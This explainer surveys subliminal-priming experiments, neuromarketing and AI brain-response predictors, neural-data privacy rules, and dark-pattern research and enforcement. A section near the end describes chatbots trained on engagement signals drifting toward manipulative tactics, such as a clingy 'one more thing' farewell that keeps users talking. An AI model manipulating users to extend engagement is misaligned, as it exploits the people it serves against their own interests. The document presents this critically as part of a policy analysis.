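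In *Subliminal priming and persuasion*, Strahan, Spencer and Zanna (2002) had 81 students go without food and drink for three hours and then eat biscuits. Half of them could drink as much water as they wanted afterwards. All the students then did a word-recognition task on a computer, which flashed either "thirst" and "dry" or the neutral words "pirate" and "won" for 16 milliseconds at a time. A row of x's immediately covered each word. Finally, the students tasted two very sweet drinks. Among the thirsty students, those shown the thirst words drank more than those shown the neutral words, although they did not say they felt thirstier. The thirst words made no detectable difference to students who had drunk water.

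In a second experiment, 35 thirsty students read advertisements for two sports drinks, one promising to quench thirst and the other to restore electrolytes. They then divided nine discount coupons between the two. After thirst primes, 76% took more coupons for the thirst-quenching drink, compared with 42% after neutral primes. Across this experiment and two follow-ups, the figures were 70% and 50%.

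Strahan and colleagues checked awareness more carefully than many researchers. They asked 46 other students to pick each hidden word from four options. The students chose the thirst words 24.6% of the time when the computer had flashed them and 26.1% when it had not, which is about what guessing would produce. But Muscarella and colleagues caution that identification tests like this can underestimate awareness.

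The results are less solid, and several only just reach statistical significance. In the first experiment, thirsty and non-thirsty students did not differ significantly in how they responded to the primes (p = 0.15), so the data do not firmly establish that thirst was necessary. The hidden words made an ordinary, readable advertisement more persuasive without naming a product themselves, which is quite different from what Vicary claimed.

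Karremans, Stroebe and Claus (2006) came closer to Vicary's claim in *Beyond Vicary's fantasies* by flashing a brand name below awareness. During a visual task, participants saw 25 flashes of either "Lipton Ice" or a nonsense string of similar letters. They then chose on screen between Lipton Ice and a mineral water. The brand name made participants more likely to choose Lipton Ice, but only if they were thirsty.

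In 2015 the BBC tested subliminal advertising on the audience of a radio science programme. According to Marsden's *Kingsman*, a post on a digital wellbeing blog, the programme gave people crisps to make them thirsty and showed them a clip from the spy drama *Spooks*. For half of them, the word "Lipton" appeared for 10 milliseconds every five seconds. In that half, 46% chose Lipton tea over water, compared with 37% of the rest.

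Marsden's verdict that it "worked – sort of" is too generous. The test included only 98 people, and if the two groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The test does not show that the technique fails, either, since the figures are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 28-point rise.

Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice*, a 2024 conference abstract, reports a larger and more informative attempt, with two experiments in which a drinks brand was shown below awareness. The first, with 230 people, gave some hints of an effect. In the second, the researchers made 146 people as thirsty as they could, and the brand had no effect on what they chose. One would expect this result if the earlier effect was a fluke or much smaller than it seemed.

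Better-known research on whether reading words associated with old age makes people walk more slowly has a similar history. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) argues that psychologists published failures to replicate the effect as discoveries about when it occurs. Large preregistered studies then mostly failed to find it. The condition that people must be thirsty for subliminal priming to work could have arisen in the same way. The comparison is indirect because the words about old age were not hidden, but Strahan and colleagues relied on work by the same psychologists when they argued that subliminal priming was powerful.

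At most, these experiments support a small, short-lived effect on people who already want that kind of product and are about to choose, and even that effect is now in doubt. They do not support Vicary's popcorn figures. His flashes were supposedly about fifty times shorter than those used by Strahan and colleagues, whose participants sat 30 centimetres from the screen and chose within minutes.

### Was it pointless to ban a weak technique?

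If hidden messages hardly change what people buy, a ban on them protects people from very little, and regulators may have wasted their time. This is a fair objection to the claim that the ban prevented mass manipulation.

But regulators in 1958 did not have this evidence, and the psychologists they might have consulted were unsure. That April, Richard Cutler of the University of Michigan told an advertising conference that there was no conclusive proof either way. The Michigan Daily's *Professors See Uncertainty In Subliminal Perception* (1958) reported that he still thought subliminal stimulation could probably change behaviour significantly. He said that tampering with people's motives was "at best risky, and at worst completely unethical and dangerous".

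Cutler and two Michigan colleagues, James McConnell and Elton McNeil, set out their position in *The American Psychologist* that year. According to a summary in Scientific American's *Don't Blame Psychologists (Do) for Subliminal Advertising* (1958), they dismissed Vicary's test as vague and uncontrolled, and pointed out that their profession's code of ethics forbade using psychological techniques for "devious purposes". Their objection therefore did not depend on believing the popcorn figures. It was partly self-interested, since they feared that public disgust with subliminal advertising would extend to psychologists. The code they cited did not bind advertisers.

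Two separate arguments support banning a technique that may not work, and one is precaution. A ban makes sense if the expected harm it prevents, meaning the probability that the technique works times the damage it would then do, is greater than the harm the ban itself causes. This ban took away nothing useful, so it did almost no harm, and even a small chance of harm from the technique was enough to justify it. Precaution was a good reason to act in 1958. It is a weaker reason now, and it would never have justified banning something people valued on suspicion alone.

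Waiting for proof would also have taken a long time. Suppose the technique raised a product's share from 47% to 53%, as in Trappey's higher estimate. A regulator would need about 1,100 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, far more than Huestegge or the BBC had. An effects-based standard would have been almost useless against an influence this small, even though six extra percentage points would be valuable to a seller with millions of customers.

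The other argument is that secrecy wrongs people whatever its effect. Showing viewers a hidden word that leaves no impression on them is like trying a locked door in order to burgle a house. The attempt is wrong, but less serious than a burglary. This reasoning fits the American rules, which depend on intent or cover failed attempts, better than it fits heavy penalties.

It is harder to say whether the message itself has to be secret or only its influence. In one follow-up, Strahan and colleagues showed some students the thirst words for 300 milliseconds, long enough to read. Of these students, 66% preferred the thirst-quenching drink, almost the same as the 64% among students for whom the words were hidden. The researchers' explanation is that the students who could read the words had little chance to realise that the words might affect their choice of drink. If subliminal messages are wrong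 because they influence people without their realising it, the readable words were just as wrong, and so is much ordinary advertising.

A ban on subliminal stimuli makes more sense if the wrong is hiding the message itself. As Judge Whitehead reasoned in the Judas Priest case, people cannot weigh or answer a message they do not know about. This is a good reason to keep the ban even if the technique has little effect, but it does not apply to a chatbot's covert persuasion.

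It is also unclear whether disclosure would have been enough. Verwijmeren, Karremans and colleagues found in 2013 that a warning protected people from subliminal primes, whether it came before or after the primes. The Psychologist, a British magazine, notes that the warning in this experiment was obviously connected to the decision and that nobody knows how long the protection would last in everyday life. If the finding is right, Vicary's offer to have stations tell viewers in advance might have removed most of any effect his messages had. But other researchers have struggled to produce the effect that the warning blocked.

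## Neuromarketing: measuring responses people do not report

Neuromarketing raises a different problem from subliminal advertising. The audience can see and hear everything in the finished advertisement, but they do not know that the advertiser may have chosen this version by measuring how test viewers' brains and bodies reacted, including reactions those viewers never mentioned.

### What the instruments measure

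Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) tried most of the common methods on the same television commercials. The most expensive is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Busy parts of the brain draw in oxygen-rich blood, and a scanner can locate this change to within about a millimetre, though the change takes a few seconds to appear. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks activity much faster than fMRI but misses the deeper regions, including those most closely linked to wanting things.

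Other instruments record bodily responses. An eye tracker bounces infrared light off the eye to work out where a person is looking and for how long. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which shows that something has stirred them but not whether they liked it. Facial coding, which Venkatraman and colleagues did not test, needs only a webcam and software that classifies facial movements as signs of emotions such as amusement or disgust.

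All of these responses are implicit, so a researcher has to infer what they mean, which is easy to get wrong. In 2011 the marketing writer Martin Lindstrom argued in *The New York Times* that people literally love their iPhones. His evidence was that the phones activated a brain region called the insula. More than 40 neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all brain-imaging studies, and that researchers often link it to unpleasant feelings.

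Advertisers use these measurements to choose between versions of an ad. Suppose an agency shows five cuts of a 30-second commercial to 30 paid volunteers. It averages their responses to each cut and keeps the cut with the strongest response, or re-edits the moments that drew weak responses and tests again. Millions of people then see an ordinary commercial. If the selection made it more persuasive, viewers may not notice the added influence, and a ban on subliminal stimuli would not cover it.

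Advertisers have long done the same thing with surveys and focus groups, but volunteers in a survey say which version they prefer, and a different version can score higher on a brain measure. Across the commercials that Venkatraman and colleagues compared with sales, people's stated liking had almost no correlation (−0.03) with activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. An advertiser who picked commercials by one measure would often have rejected those that scored highest on the other.

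### How well a small panel predicts a market

Advertisers are interested in the ventral striatum mainly because its activity might predict sales. The first good evidence that it does came from music. *A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) used scans of 27 adolescents who had listened to 15-second clips of songs by little-known artists. Each participant heard 60 of the 120 songs, chosen from their favourite genres. About three years later, the researchers looked up sales and found figures for 87 of the songs.

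Activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, correlated with the logarithm of sales at 0.32, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. The adolescents' own ratings correlated at only 0.11, which was not statistically significant. When Berns and Moore used brain activity to pick out songs that would sell more than 15,000 copies, they identified only 30% of them, though they correctly rejected 80% of the rest.

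With only 87 songs, chance could explain the difference between the correlations of 0.32 for brain activity and 0.11 for the teenagers' answers, so the study does not establish that the scans captured something the answers missed. Berns and Moore also acknowledge that better questions might have produced better forecasts.

In *From Neural Responses to Population Behavior* (2012), Falk, Berkman and Lieberman studied three television campaigns that promoted a telephone line for people trying to quit smoking. They scanned about 30 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day and wanted to stop, as they watched the ads. They then compared calls to the line in the month before each campaign with calls in the month after. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, predicted which campaigns did better, but the smokers' own judgements did not.

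The small number of campaigns weakens this result. Three campaigns can be ranked in only six ways, so a random guess has a one in six chance of getting the order right. A larger follow-up, *Functional brain imaging predicts public health campaign success*, used responses to 400,000 emails. Brain activity and self-reports together explained up to 65% of the variation in how well messages did. Brain activity helped predict responses for strong negative arguments against smoking but not for neutral images.

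In the broadest comparison, Venkatraman and colleagues tested 37 commercials on 277 people. Only 29 of the participants provided usable brain scans, and another 29 had EEG recordings. For 26 of the commercials, the researchers could estimate an advertising elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales when exposure to the advertisement rises by 1%. The advertising industry's research foundation and several companies paid for the work.

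Surveys were by far the best single predictor of elasticity. The researchers then added each of the other methods to the surveys in turn and compared adjusted R², which measures how much variation a model explains after a penalty for each extra variable. Adding fMRI raised it by 59.4%, from about 0.54 to 0.86, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.011). Adding EEG, eye tracking or body measures such as skin conductance lowered it.

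This result is less reliable than it looks. The model with fMRI had 19 coefficients to estimate from only 26 commercials, and a model that flexible can fit chance patterns in the data. Correcting for the five methods tested also raises the p-value just above the usual 5% threshold. EEG may have performed poorly partly because the researchers averaged each response over the full 30 seconds, which discarded the fast changes that EEG is good at recording.

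Later studies have mostly pointed the same way. Dmochowski, Bezdek and colleagues (2014), in *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing*, got better results from EEG by measuring how similarly different viewers' brains responded to a television programme. This similarity predicted a large audience's ratings more accurately than it predicted the ratings of the viewers they measured. *When Brain Beats Behavior* reports that brain activity predicted which crowdfunding appeals would succeed, although people's own choices did not. Dolan (2026), in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?*, describes a study of packaged goods in which surveys best predicted whether shop managers would stock an item, while fMRI best predicted how well it sold.

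Replications have been less consistent. Stallen, Borg and Knutson (2021), in *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*, first scanned 34 people looking at share prices. Activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast whether a price would rise or fall, and activity in the insula forecast when it would change direction. In a preregistered repeat with 39 other people and different shares, only the insula finding replicated.

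Knutson and Genevsky (2018) suggest that brain activity in a few dozen people can predict a market because people's first emotional reactions are more alike than their final decisions, which also depend on things like budgets and habits. Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, found support for this in two experiments. Forecasts based on behaviour depended on how well the participants represented the market, but forecasts based on brain activity remained significant whether or not the sample was representative.

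The field is still small, and the same few laboratories produced much of the evidence. *Central EEG Beta/Alpha Ratio Predicts the Population-Wide Efficiency of Advertisements* notes that studies using EEG, the cheaper method, are particularly scarce. fMRI probably adds something to a good survey, but the evidence that cheaper instruments do is weaker.

A rough calculation shows how much the information might be worth. If an advertiser tests n versions and keeps the one with the highest score, the expected gain over picking at random is

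gain = r × m(n)

Here r is the correlation between the score and the advertisement's real effect, and m(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. The gain is in standard deviations of the real effect. For five versions, m is about 1.16, so a measure as good as the one for songs, with a correlation of 0.32, would yield 0.32 × 1.16, or 0.37 standard deviations. If the versions' effects on sales had a standard deviation of two percentage points, the advertiser would gain about 0.7 percentage points. Five cuts of one commercial differ less than 87 songs do, so the correlation would probably be lower.

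### Predicting brain responses without a scanner

Scanning is slow and expensive, which has limited how many versions of an ad an advertiser can test. AI models that predict brain responses could remove that limit. The best known come from Meta. *TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) described a model that won a 2025 competition to predict brain responses to films. Meta AI's *Introducing TRIBE v2* announced its successor in March 2026.

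TRIBE v2 is a model that takes video, sound and text and predicts the fMRI response over time. In *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people, and used the scans from most of these people to test the model. Its predictions were closer to a group's average response than most individual members' scans were. In the dataset where it did best, its correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of the typical participant. One person's scan is very noisy, so a good prediction can easily be closer to the average than that scan is.

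According to The Keyword, a marketing news site, Meta has not presented TRIBE v2 as an advertising tool, and the newsletter *Meta Open-Sources TRIBE v2* reports that the model's licence excludes commercial use. People have still built advertising tools on it. *Ad Brain Scorer* lets anyone upload an advertisement and scores the predicted brain activity on seven dimensions. NeuroPeer offers to predict how brains will respond to marketing "without a single participant".

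The advertising trade is taking an interest in predicting how people respond to advertisements. MediaPost's *AI Database Tests Ads Against Human Emotions, Matches Consumer Responses* (2026) covers a system that predicts emotional reactions, and *ViASNet* (2026) predicts where viewers of video advertisements will look. *Diferenciação em xeque* (2026), an opinion column in Brazil's Meio e Mensagem, asks what advantage advertisers would have left if platforms offered neural pre-testing to everyone.

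It is doubtful whether any of this works yet for TRIBE. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) compared the strength of the brain response that TRIBE predicted during the first minute of 48 YouTube videos with the moments viewers replayed most often. The correlation was 0.058 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.15) after adjusting for position in the video. The loudness of the soundtrack predicted replays about as well. TRIBE's predictions did not track views or likes either, but this was a weak test because all the videos were already popular.

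The failure may have occurred because the predictions Sahu and Pandey used covered the brain's surface and left out the nucleus accumbens, where the studies of songs and commercials had found their signal. Sahu and Pandey also suspect that training a model to predict the average viewer removes the variation that matters for behaviour. Neither problem looks permanent, and TRIBE v2 already predicts some deep regions, though less accurately.

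Other researchers use predicted brain responses to create new material. *NEvo* (2026) describes a method that generates videos, predicts how strongly each would activate a chosen brain region, and combines and alters the best ones over several generations. *NeuroVolve* (2025) does something similar with images, using models of particular people's brains. The purpose is neuroscience, and activating a brain region is not the same as selling a product. But advertisers also measure responses and select the material that does best, and these methods allow that process to be repeated for as many rounds as someone will pay for, without scanning anyone.

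### The argument about a "buy button"

Campaigners worried about this long before the evidence existed. In late 2003 Commercial Alert, an American group that Ralph Nader co-founded, asked Emory University in Atlanta to stop neuromarketing research linked to a local company, BrightHouse. It then complained to the federal office that oversees research on human subjects. The group accused Emory of looking for a "buy button" in the brain, and argued that companies would use the results to sell products that make people ill, such as tobacco, alcohol and junk food.

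The complaint was an awkward fit for that office because Commercial Alert was worried about harm to future customers, not to the volunteers in the scanner. Federal rules on human research were not written to protect those customers. Under those rules, ethics boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying what the research discovers.

In *Neuroethics of Neuromarketing* (2008), Murphy, Illes and Reiner distinguished protecting people whom the research might harm or exploit from protecting consumers' autonomy. They thought the second would become urgent if neuromarketing ever became effective enough. They proposed an industry code of ethics that included consent, honest claims about results, and protection of vulnerable groups from exploitation by marketers.

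Ariely and Berns (2010), in *Neuromarketing: The Hope and Hype of Neuroimaging in Business*, focused more on whether the technique was useful. They doubted that scanning would soon be cheaper than ordinary market research, and thought it might be most useful while a company was still designing a product. Berns and Moore later cited the article when noting that the industry lacked prospective data, meaning scans made before anyone knew the sales figures. Their song study was partly an attempt to fill that gap.

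Many neuroscientists regard the "buy button", a brain region that makes people buy when an advertisement activates it, as a myth. "Brain scam?", a 2004 editorial in *Nature Neuroscience*, suggested that the main victims of neuromarketing might be the companies paying for it. Later results support the sceptics on the central point. A measure that misses 70% of hit songs is only a forecasting aid, and there is no sign of such a region.

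The sceptics' argument does not answer the whole complaint, because an advertiser can profit from small, repeated improvements without a "buy button". Commercial Alert's objection to selling tobacco more effectively would apply even if the technique worked only slightly. But Falk and colleagues used the same technique to help people give up smoking. Anyone who approves of that study can hardly object to brain measurement itself, so the objection has to be about what the advertiser is selling or how the chosen message works on its audience.

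### What the rules cover

The industry wrote its own code, which Nagel (2012) announced on behalf of a trade body, the Neuromarketing Science and Business Association (NMSBA). Its stated aims were to restore public confidence, protect participants' privacy and protect buyers of neuromarketing services. Under the code, participants must understand the study before they consent, and they can withdraw at any time. Researchers may not use a study to make participants a sales offer. They must report honestly to clients, who have a right to audit the work.

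People who later see the advertisement get nothing comparable. The code's article on children covers only those who take part in studies, for whom a parent must consent. The code omits the protection for vulnerable consumers that Murphy and colleagues had proposed. Under another article, anyone with concerns about a known project should take them to the association before sharing them widely. The penalty for breaking the code is loss of membership.

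France went much further with brain imaging. An official answer published by the Assemblée nationale traces Article 16-14 of the Civil Code to the bioethics law of 7 July 2011. As translated in French Business Law's *Article 16-14 of the French Civil Code*, the article allows brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and forensic examinations, with written consent that the person can revoke at any time. Desmoulin-Canselier (2020) points out in *La loi de bioéthique protège-t-elle contre le neurodéterminisme ?* that this is a closed list. Advertising is not on it, so a company may not scan people to test a commercial even if they volunteer.

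The 2021 revision concerned the courts. *Amendement No 873*, by the bill's rapporteur, Berta (2021), excluded functional imaging, which shows the brain at work, from forensic examinations. The national ethics committee had already noted in *Avis 116* that using scans outside medicine raised new ethical questions.

The French rule clearly bans brain imaging based on its purpose, but it has obvious gaps. A university can still study advertising as scientific research. The rule also may not cover EEG, which records brain activity without necessarily producing an image of it. *Amendement No 437* (Eliaou, Mbaye and colleagues, 2020), an earlier amendment, would have extended the article to techniques for "exploration" of brain activity, but the final text refers only to imaging. The article also doesn't stop a French broadcaster from showing a commercial that an agency tested in a scanner abroad.

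At least four American states have added neural data to their privacy laws since 2024. The laws define it differently, so they don't all cover the same instruments.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Data from the brain or the rest of the nervous system, if used or intended for identifying people | Consent before use |
| California, in force 2025 | Data from the brain or the rest of the nervous system, unless inferred from non-neural information | Notice, and a right to limit some uses |
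| Montana, in force 2025 | Data from the brain or the rest of the nervous system, excluding later physical effects such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | Express consent |
| Connecticut, in force 2026 | Data from the central nervous system only | Consent before use |
| EU AI Act | AI that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons; elsewhere, mainly notice to the person and duties for high-risk systems |
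| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Neural data and other data that can reveal mental states | Advice to governments, with no binding force |

Colorado's condition may exclude neuromarketing data, because a firm testing a commercial has no reason to identify anybody from their brainwaves. Connecticut's law covers EEG and fMRI but not skin conductance. Eye tracking and facial coding mostly fall outside all four definitions, although ordinary privacy law may still apply. A response that TRIBE predicts from a video is not a measurement of anyone's nervous system, so none of these laws would treat it as the viewer's neural data.

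The EU's AI Act covers facial coding more directly. An agency that used it on its own staff at work could break the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace. The ban would not apply to paid volunteers in a laboratory, but the agency would have to tell them that the system was reading their emotions. The same duty would apply to an advertising screen that read the faces of passers-by. Here the people measured are also the audience, but the notice would cover only the camera, not how the advertiser had chosen the message.

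UNESCO's recommendation comes closest to protecting audiences. Smedley (2025) reports that member states adopted it in Samarkand and that it took effect on 12 November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, it advises governments to prohibit the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, the software that selects what people see next. It also advises them to restrict the use of neural data for nudging, ban the use of neurotechnology to market to people while they sleep, and set specific rules for neuromarketing. UNESCO says the recommendation covers data that can be used to infer mental states, which might include gaze or facial expressions. So far it is only advice, which governments can ignore.

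### The people measured and the people influenced

Suppose a company tests a commercial on 30 volunteers and follows every rule that applies outside France. It explains the study, keeps the volunteers' data secure and deletes the data on request. It then shows the winning version to ten million people, who have no right to know about the test. A viewer who feels manipulated has no ground for complaint under the measurement rules and would have to rely on general advertising law, for example by showing that the commercial misled them.

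There is a case for leaving things this way. The audience sees the whole advertisement, and the law already deals with false claims in it. Few people think viewers need special protection from a commercial that did well in a focus group. If two agencies made identical commercials, one by using brain scans and the other by luck, it would be strange to ban only the one made with scans.

This argument is persuasive for a single commercial, because the measured advantage is modest, but less so for a process that repeatedly selects by implicit responses. People in a focus group can object to a version that feels manipulative, but selecting by brain activity or time spent leaves those objections out. For example, a company that selected chatbot farewells only by time spent would choose the "one more thing" hook, even though people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

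Developers who train chatbots on clicks and ratings run a similar loop, except that the person measured and the person influenced are often the same. If a user stays another ten minutes after the chatbot says a clingy goodbye, that counts as engagement, and the next version they talk to may be a little clingier. The old division between participants and audience is therefore hard to apply.

Rules for participants might therefore work better for chatbots than for television. A company that needed informed consent before using someone's behaviour in training would at least be asking the people it might influence, and they could refuse, as a neuromarketing volunteer can by taking off the electrodes.

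Unfortunately, the people measured and the people who use the chatbot overlap only partly. Some of those measured are not ordinary users, such as the paid annotators who ranked answers for Meta's social chatbots. Developers also pool signals from many users, so someone who opted out would still talk to a chatbot shaped by everyone else. That person would be in much the same position as a neuromarketing volunteer, who can withdraw from the test but cannot change what the audience sees.

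The two loops also measure different things. A thumbs-up is closer to a survey answer than to a brain scan. Session length is an implicit response, but unlike a brain scan it needs no theory linking it to behaviour, because it is already the behaviour, and often the one the company is paid for. The weak correlations that limit neuromarketing would not limit a chatbot company that only wants to keep people talking, although they would matter if it wanted to know whether the conversation did people any good.

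Training a model to persuade also allows selection from many more versions. In the earlier calculation, choosing the best of five versions gained 0.37 standard deviations. With the same mediocre measure and 1,000 versions, the gain would be about 1.04, if the correlation held up under that much selection. No advertiser would produce 1,000 commercials for a scanner study, but a model can easily write 1,000 replies, and training can then start the next round from the successful ones. A chatbot can also respond to what each user has just told it, whereas a commercial is chosen for its average effect and stays the same for everyone.

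Existing rules on measurement would cover very little of this. Clicks, ratings and session lengths are not neural data under the state laws. Inferring a user's mood from typed words does not count as emotion recognition under the AI Act, because the Commission's guidelines do not treat ordinary text as biometric data. A company could therefore need permission to record a volunteer's brainwaves for half an hour but not, under these rules, to learn from months of that person's conversations.

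## Dark patterns: from named tricks to tests of effect

Online shops were learning from their customers' behaviour long before chatbots did. In an A/B test, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a page and keeps the version that sells more. The company doesn't need to know why it sells more, and rarely asks visitors' permission. If a version does better because people overlook the "no thanks" button, it still wins the test. Dark patterns often come out of tests like this, which makes them the closest precedent for trained persuasion.

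The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark patterns" in 2010 and started a website to collect and name the tricks. "Confirmshaming" means wording a refusal to make people feel bad about choosing it ("No thanks, I hate saving money"). A "roach motel" is a service that is easy to join but hard to leave. "Sneak into basket" means adding an item the customer never picked.

Once the tricks had names, researchers could count them. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) ran an automated search of about 11,000 shopping sites and found 1,818 examples of 15 types. 183 of the sites used outright deception, such as countdown timers that restarted when they reached zero.

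But a court cannot tell what is illegal from a list of names alone, so regulators also needed a general test. Many dark patterns resemble harmless designs. An "are you sure?" screen annoys someone cancelling a subscription but helps someone about to delete their photographs. Designers can also alter a trick until it no longer fits the description.

### The American tests

The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that does not define either adjective. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The commission does not have to prove the company meant to mislead. It considers the overall impression, so a truthful sentence in small grey type does not excuse a misleading button.

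The unfairness test can cover practices that deceive nobody, and Congress has kept it narrow. In 1978 the commission proposed restricting television advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising unfair. *The Washington Post* accused the commission of acting as a "national nanny", and Congress curbed its powers. The commission set out a stricter test in 1980, which Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

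Suppose a gym lets people join online but makes them cancel by post, and tells them this only when they try to leave. Each departing member pays $30 for an extra month. The 1980 statement counts a small harm to a large number of people as substantial, and 100,000 members would lose $3 million. The members could not reasonably have avoided a condition they did not know about. The gym might argue that requiring letters prevents fraudulent cancellations, but it would struggle to show that this benefit outweighed the $3 million loss.

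The test works less well when people lose time. According to the 1980 statement, substantial injury usually involves money and sometimes health and safety, and emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. Someone who scrolls an hour longer than intended has paid nothing, and a company could argue that they were free to put the phone down.

The commission can also enforce a more specific law on subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Companies that sell automatically renewing subscriptions online must disclose the terms clearly before taking billing details, get the customer's informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The law became more useful in 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled that the commission could not obtain refunds through its main power to seek injunctions. The commission tried to go further with a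 "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because the commission had skipped a required economic analysis.

### The European tests

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 already combined a list with general tests. An annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely stating that an offer will last only a very limited time. Other articles cover misleading and aggressive practices. As a fallback, a general clause treats a practice as unfair if it falls short of professional diligence (roughly, the care and honesty one can expect of a trader) and materially distorts consumers' behaviour, or is likely to.

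To establish material distortion, an authority only has to show that a practice is likely to appreciably impair consumers' ability to make an informed decision, and so change what they decide. Authorities usually consider the effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant, although the Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that cognitive biases can affect even this person. If a practice foreseeably affects a vulnerable group in particular, they consider the effect on an average member of that group instead.

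The EU test does not require a loss of money, but it does require a "transactional decision", a phrase that European courts and officials have read broadly. In 2013 the Court of Justice held that it included the decision to enter a shop. In non-binding guidance from 2021, the European Commission extended it to the decision to continue using an online service, for example by scrolling through a feed.

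Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied to most online platforms since February 2024, drops the reference to a transaction. It bars platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make "free and informed decisions". In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because the site sold blue "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts.

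Article 25 has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which distribute users' content to the public, so it doesn't cover an ordinary shop and probably doesn't cover a companion chatbot that holds private conversations. It also excludes any practice already covered by the 2005 directive or EU data protection law, and those laws cover many of the best-known dark patterns.

Enforcement was a problem even where the law was clear. National authorities checked 399 online shops and found 42 using fake countdown timers, according to results the Commission published in January 2023. The EU had banned such false deadlines since 2005.

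### What the experiments measured

A regulator who applies a test of effect needs to know how much a design changes people's choices. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) measured this in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They told nearly 2,000 American adults that, because their survey answers showed a concern for privacy, they would receive a data protection service, free for six months and then for a monthly fee. The service was fictional, and the researchers varied only how people could refuse it.

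In the neutral version, participants chose between "Accept" and "Decline". In the mild version, the choices were "Accept and continue (recommended)" and "Other options". Anyone who picked the second had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added several pages about identity theft, which participants could not skip immediately. It then asked a confusing final question with the answers "No, cancel" and "Yes".

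| Design | Share who signed up | Share of sign-ups due to the design |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.3% | – |
| Mild | 25.8% | 56% |
| Aggressive | 41.9% | 73% |

The last column is a simple calculation from the other figures:

share due to the design = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the sign-up rate with the dark pattern and p₀ is the rate with the neutral design. The calculation assumes that the dark pattern did not cause anyone to refuse who would have accepted the neutral offer. On that assumption, about 56% of the people who signed up under the mild design (14.5 of 25.8 percentage points) would not have done so under the neutral one.

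These effects are far larger than anything in the research on subliminal messages. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the neutral and mild designs, a researcher would need about 110 people in each group. Detecting the effect of a hidden brand name would take about 1,100 per group, on the most generous estimate. The participants were answering a survey rather than shopping, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real checkout, but a test of effect is practical here.

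The aggressive design annoyed people, but the mild one, like the chatbot's bland hook, provoked no comparable backlash. Less educated participants were significantly more susceptible to the mild design, so a regulator who assumed the average consumer was well educated would underestimate its effect.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested the tricks separately. Hiding information, asking trick questions and making it tedious to refuse worked especially well. Pressing people to act now did not increase sign-ups. False urgency is one of the oldest entries on the European blacklist, and its dishonesty is a better reason to ban it than its effect.

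Luguri and Strahilevitz suggest that courts could set a limit on designs that more than double the sign-up rate. Beyond that point, a customer who signed up probably did so because of the design. The rule is attractive because companies already run the necessary tests, but it favours products that many people want. If 60% of customers would sign up after a neutral offer, no design can double that rate. A trick that raised it to 90% would stay within the limit, even though it would add 30 sign-ups per 100 customers, twice as many as the mild design did.

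### How the FTC proved its cases

The FTC's two largest dark-pattern cases both ended in settlements in which the company admitted nothing, so the details of the conduct come mainly from the commission's complaints.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed in December 2022 to pay $520 million, of which $275 million was a penalty for breaking children's privacy law and $245 million was for refunds to players charged for items they did not mean to buy. The buttons' functions were inconsistent and a single press could trigger a purchase, so players bought things while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

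The case fitted the unfairness test well. Players had lost money, they could hardly avoid charges they did not know they were incurring, and accidental purchases benefited nobody except Epic. The commission also had evidence that Epic knew of the problem. More than a million users had complained about unwanted charges, and employees had raised concerns. According to the complaint, a designer who had hidden the refund option in a settings menu reported that no player in the latest round of testing had found it, and a superior decided to leave it there.

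The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its paid membership scheme, alleging that the company had enrolled millions of people without their informed consent and made cancelling deliberately difficult. Cancelling online took at least six clicks across four pages, with 15 options in total. Amazon staff called this process "Iliad", after Homer's poem about a long war. European customers had been able to cancel in two clicks since July 2022, when Amazon changed the process after complaints from consumer groups, so the longer American process was not technically necessary.

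Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, a few days into the trial. It paid a civil penalty of $1 billion and set aside $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million people. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

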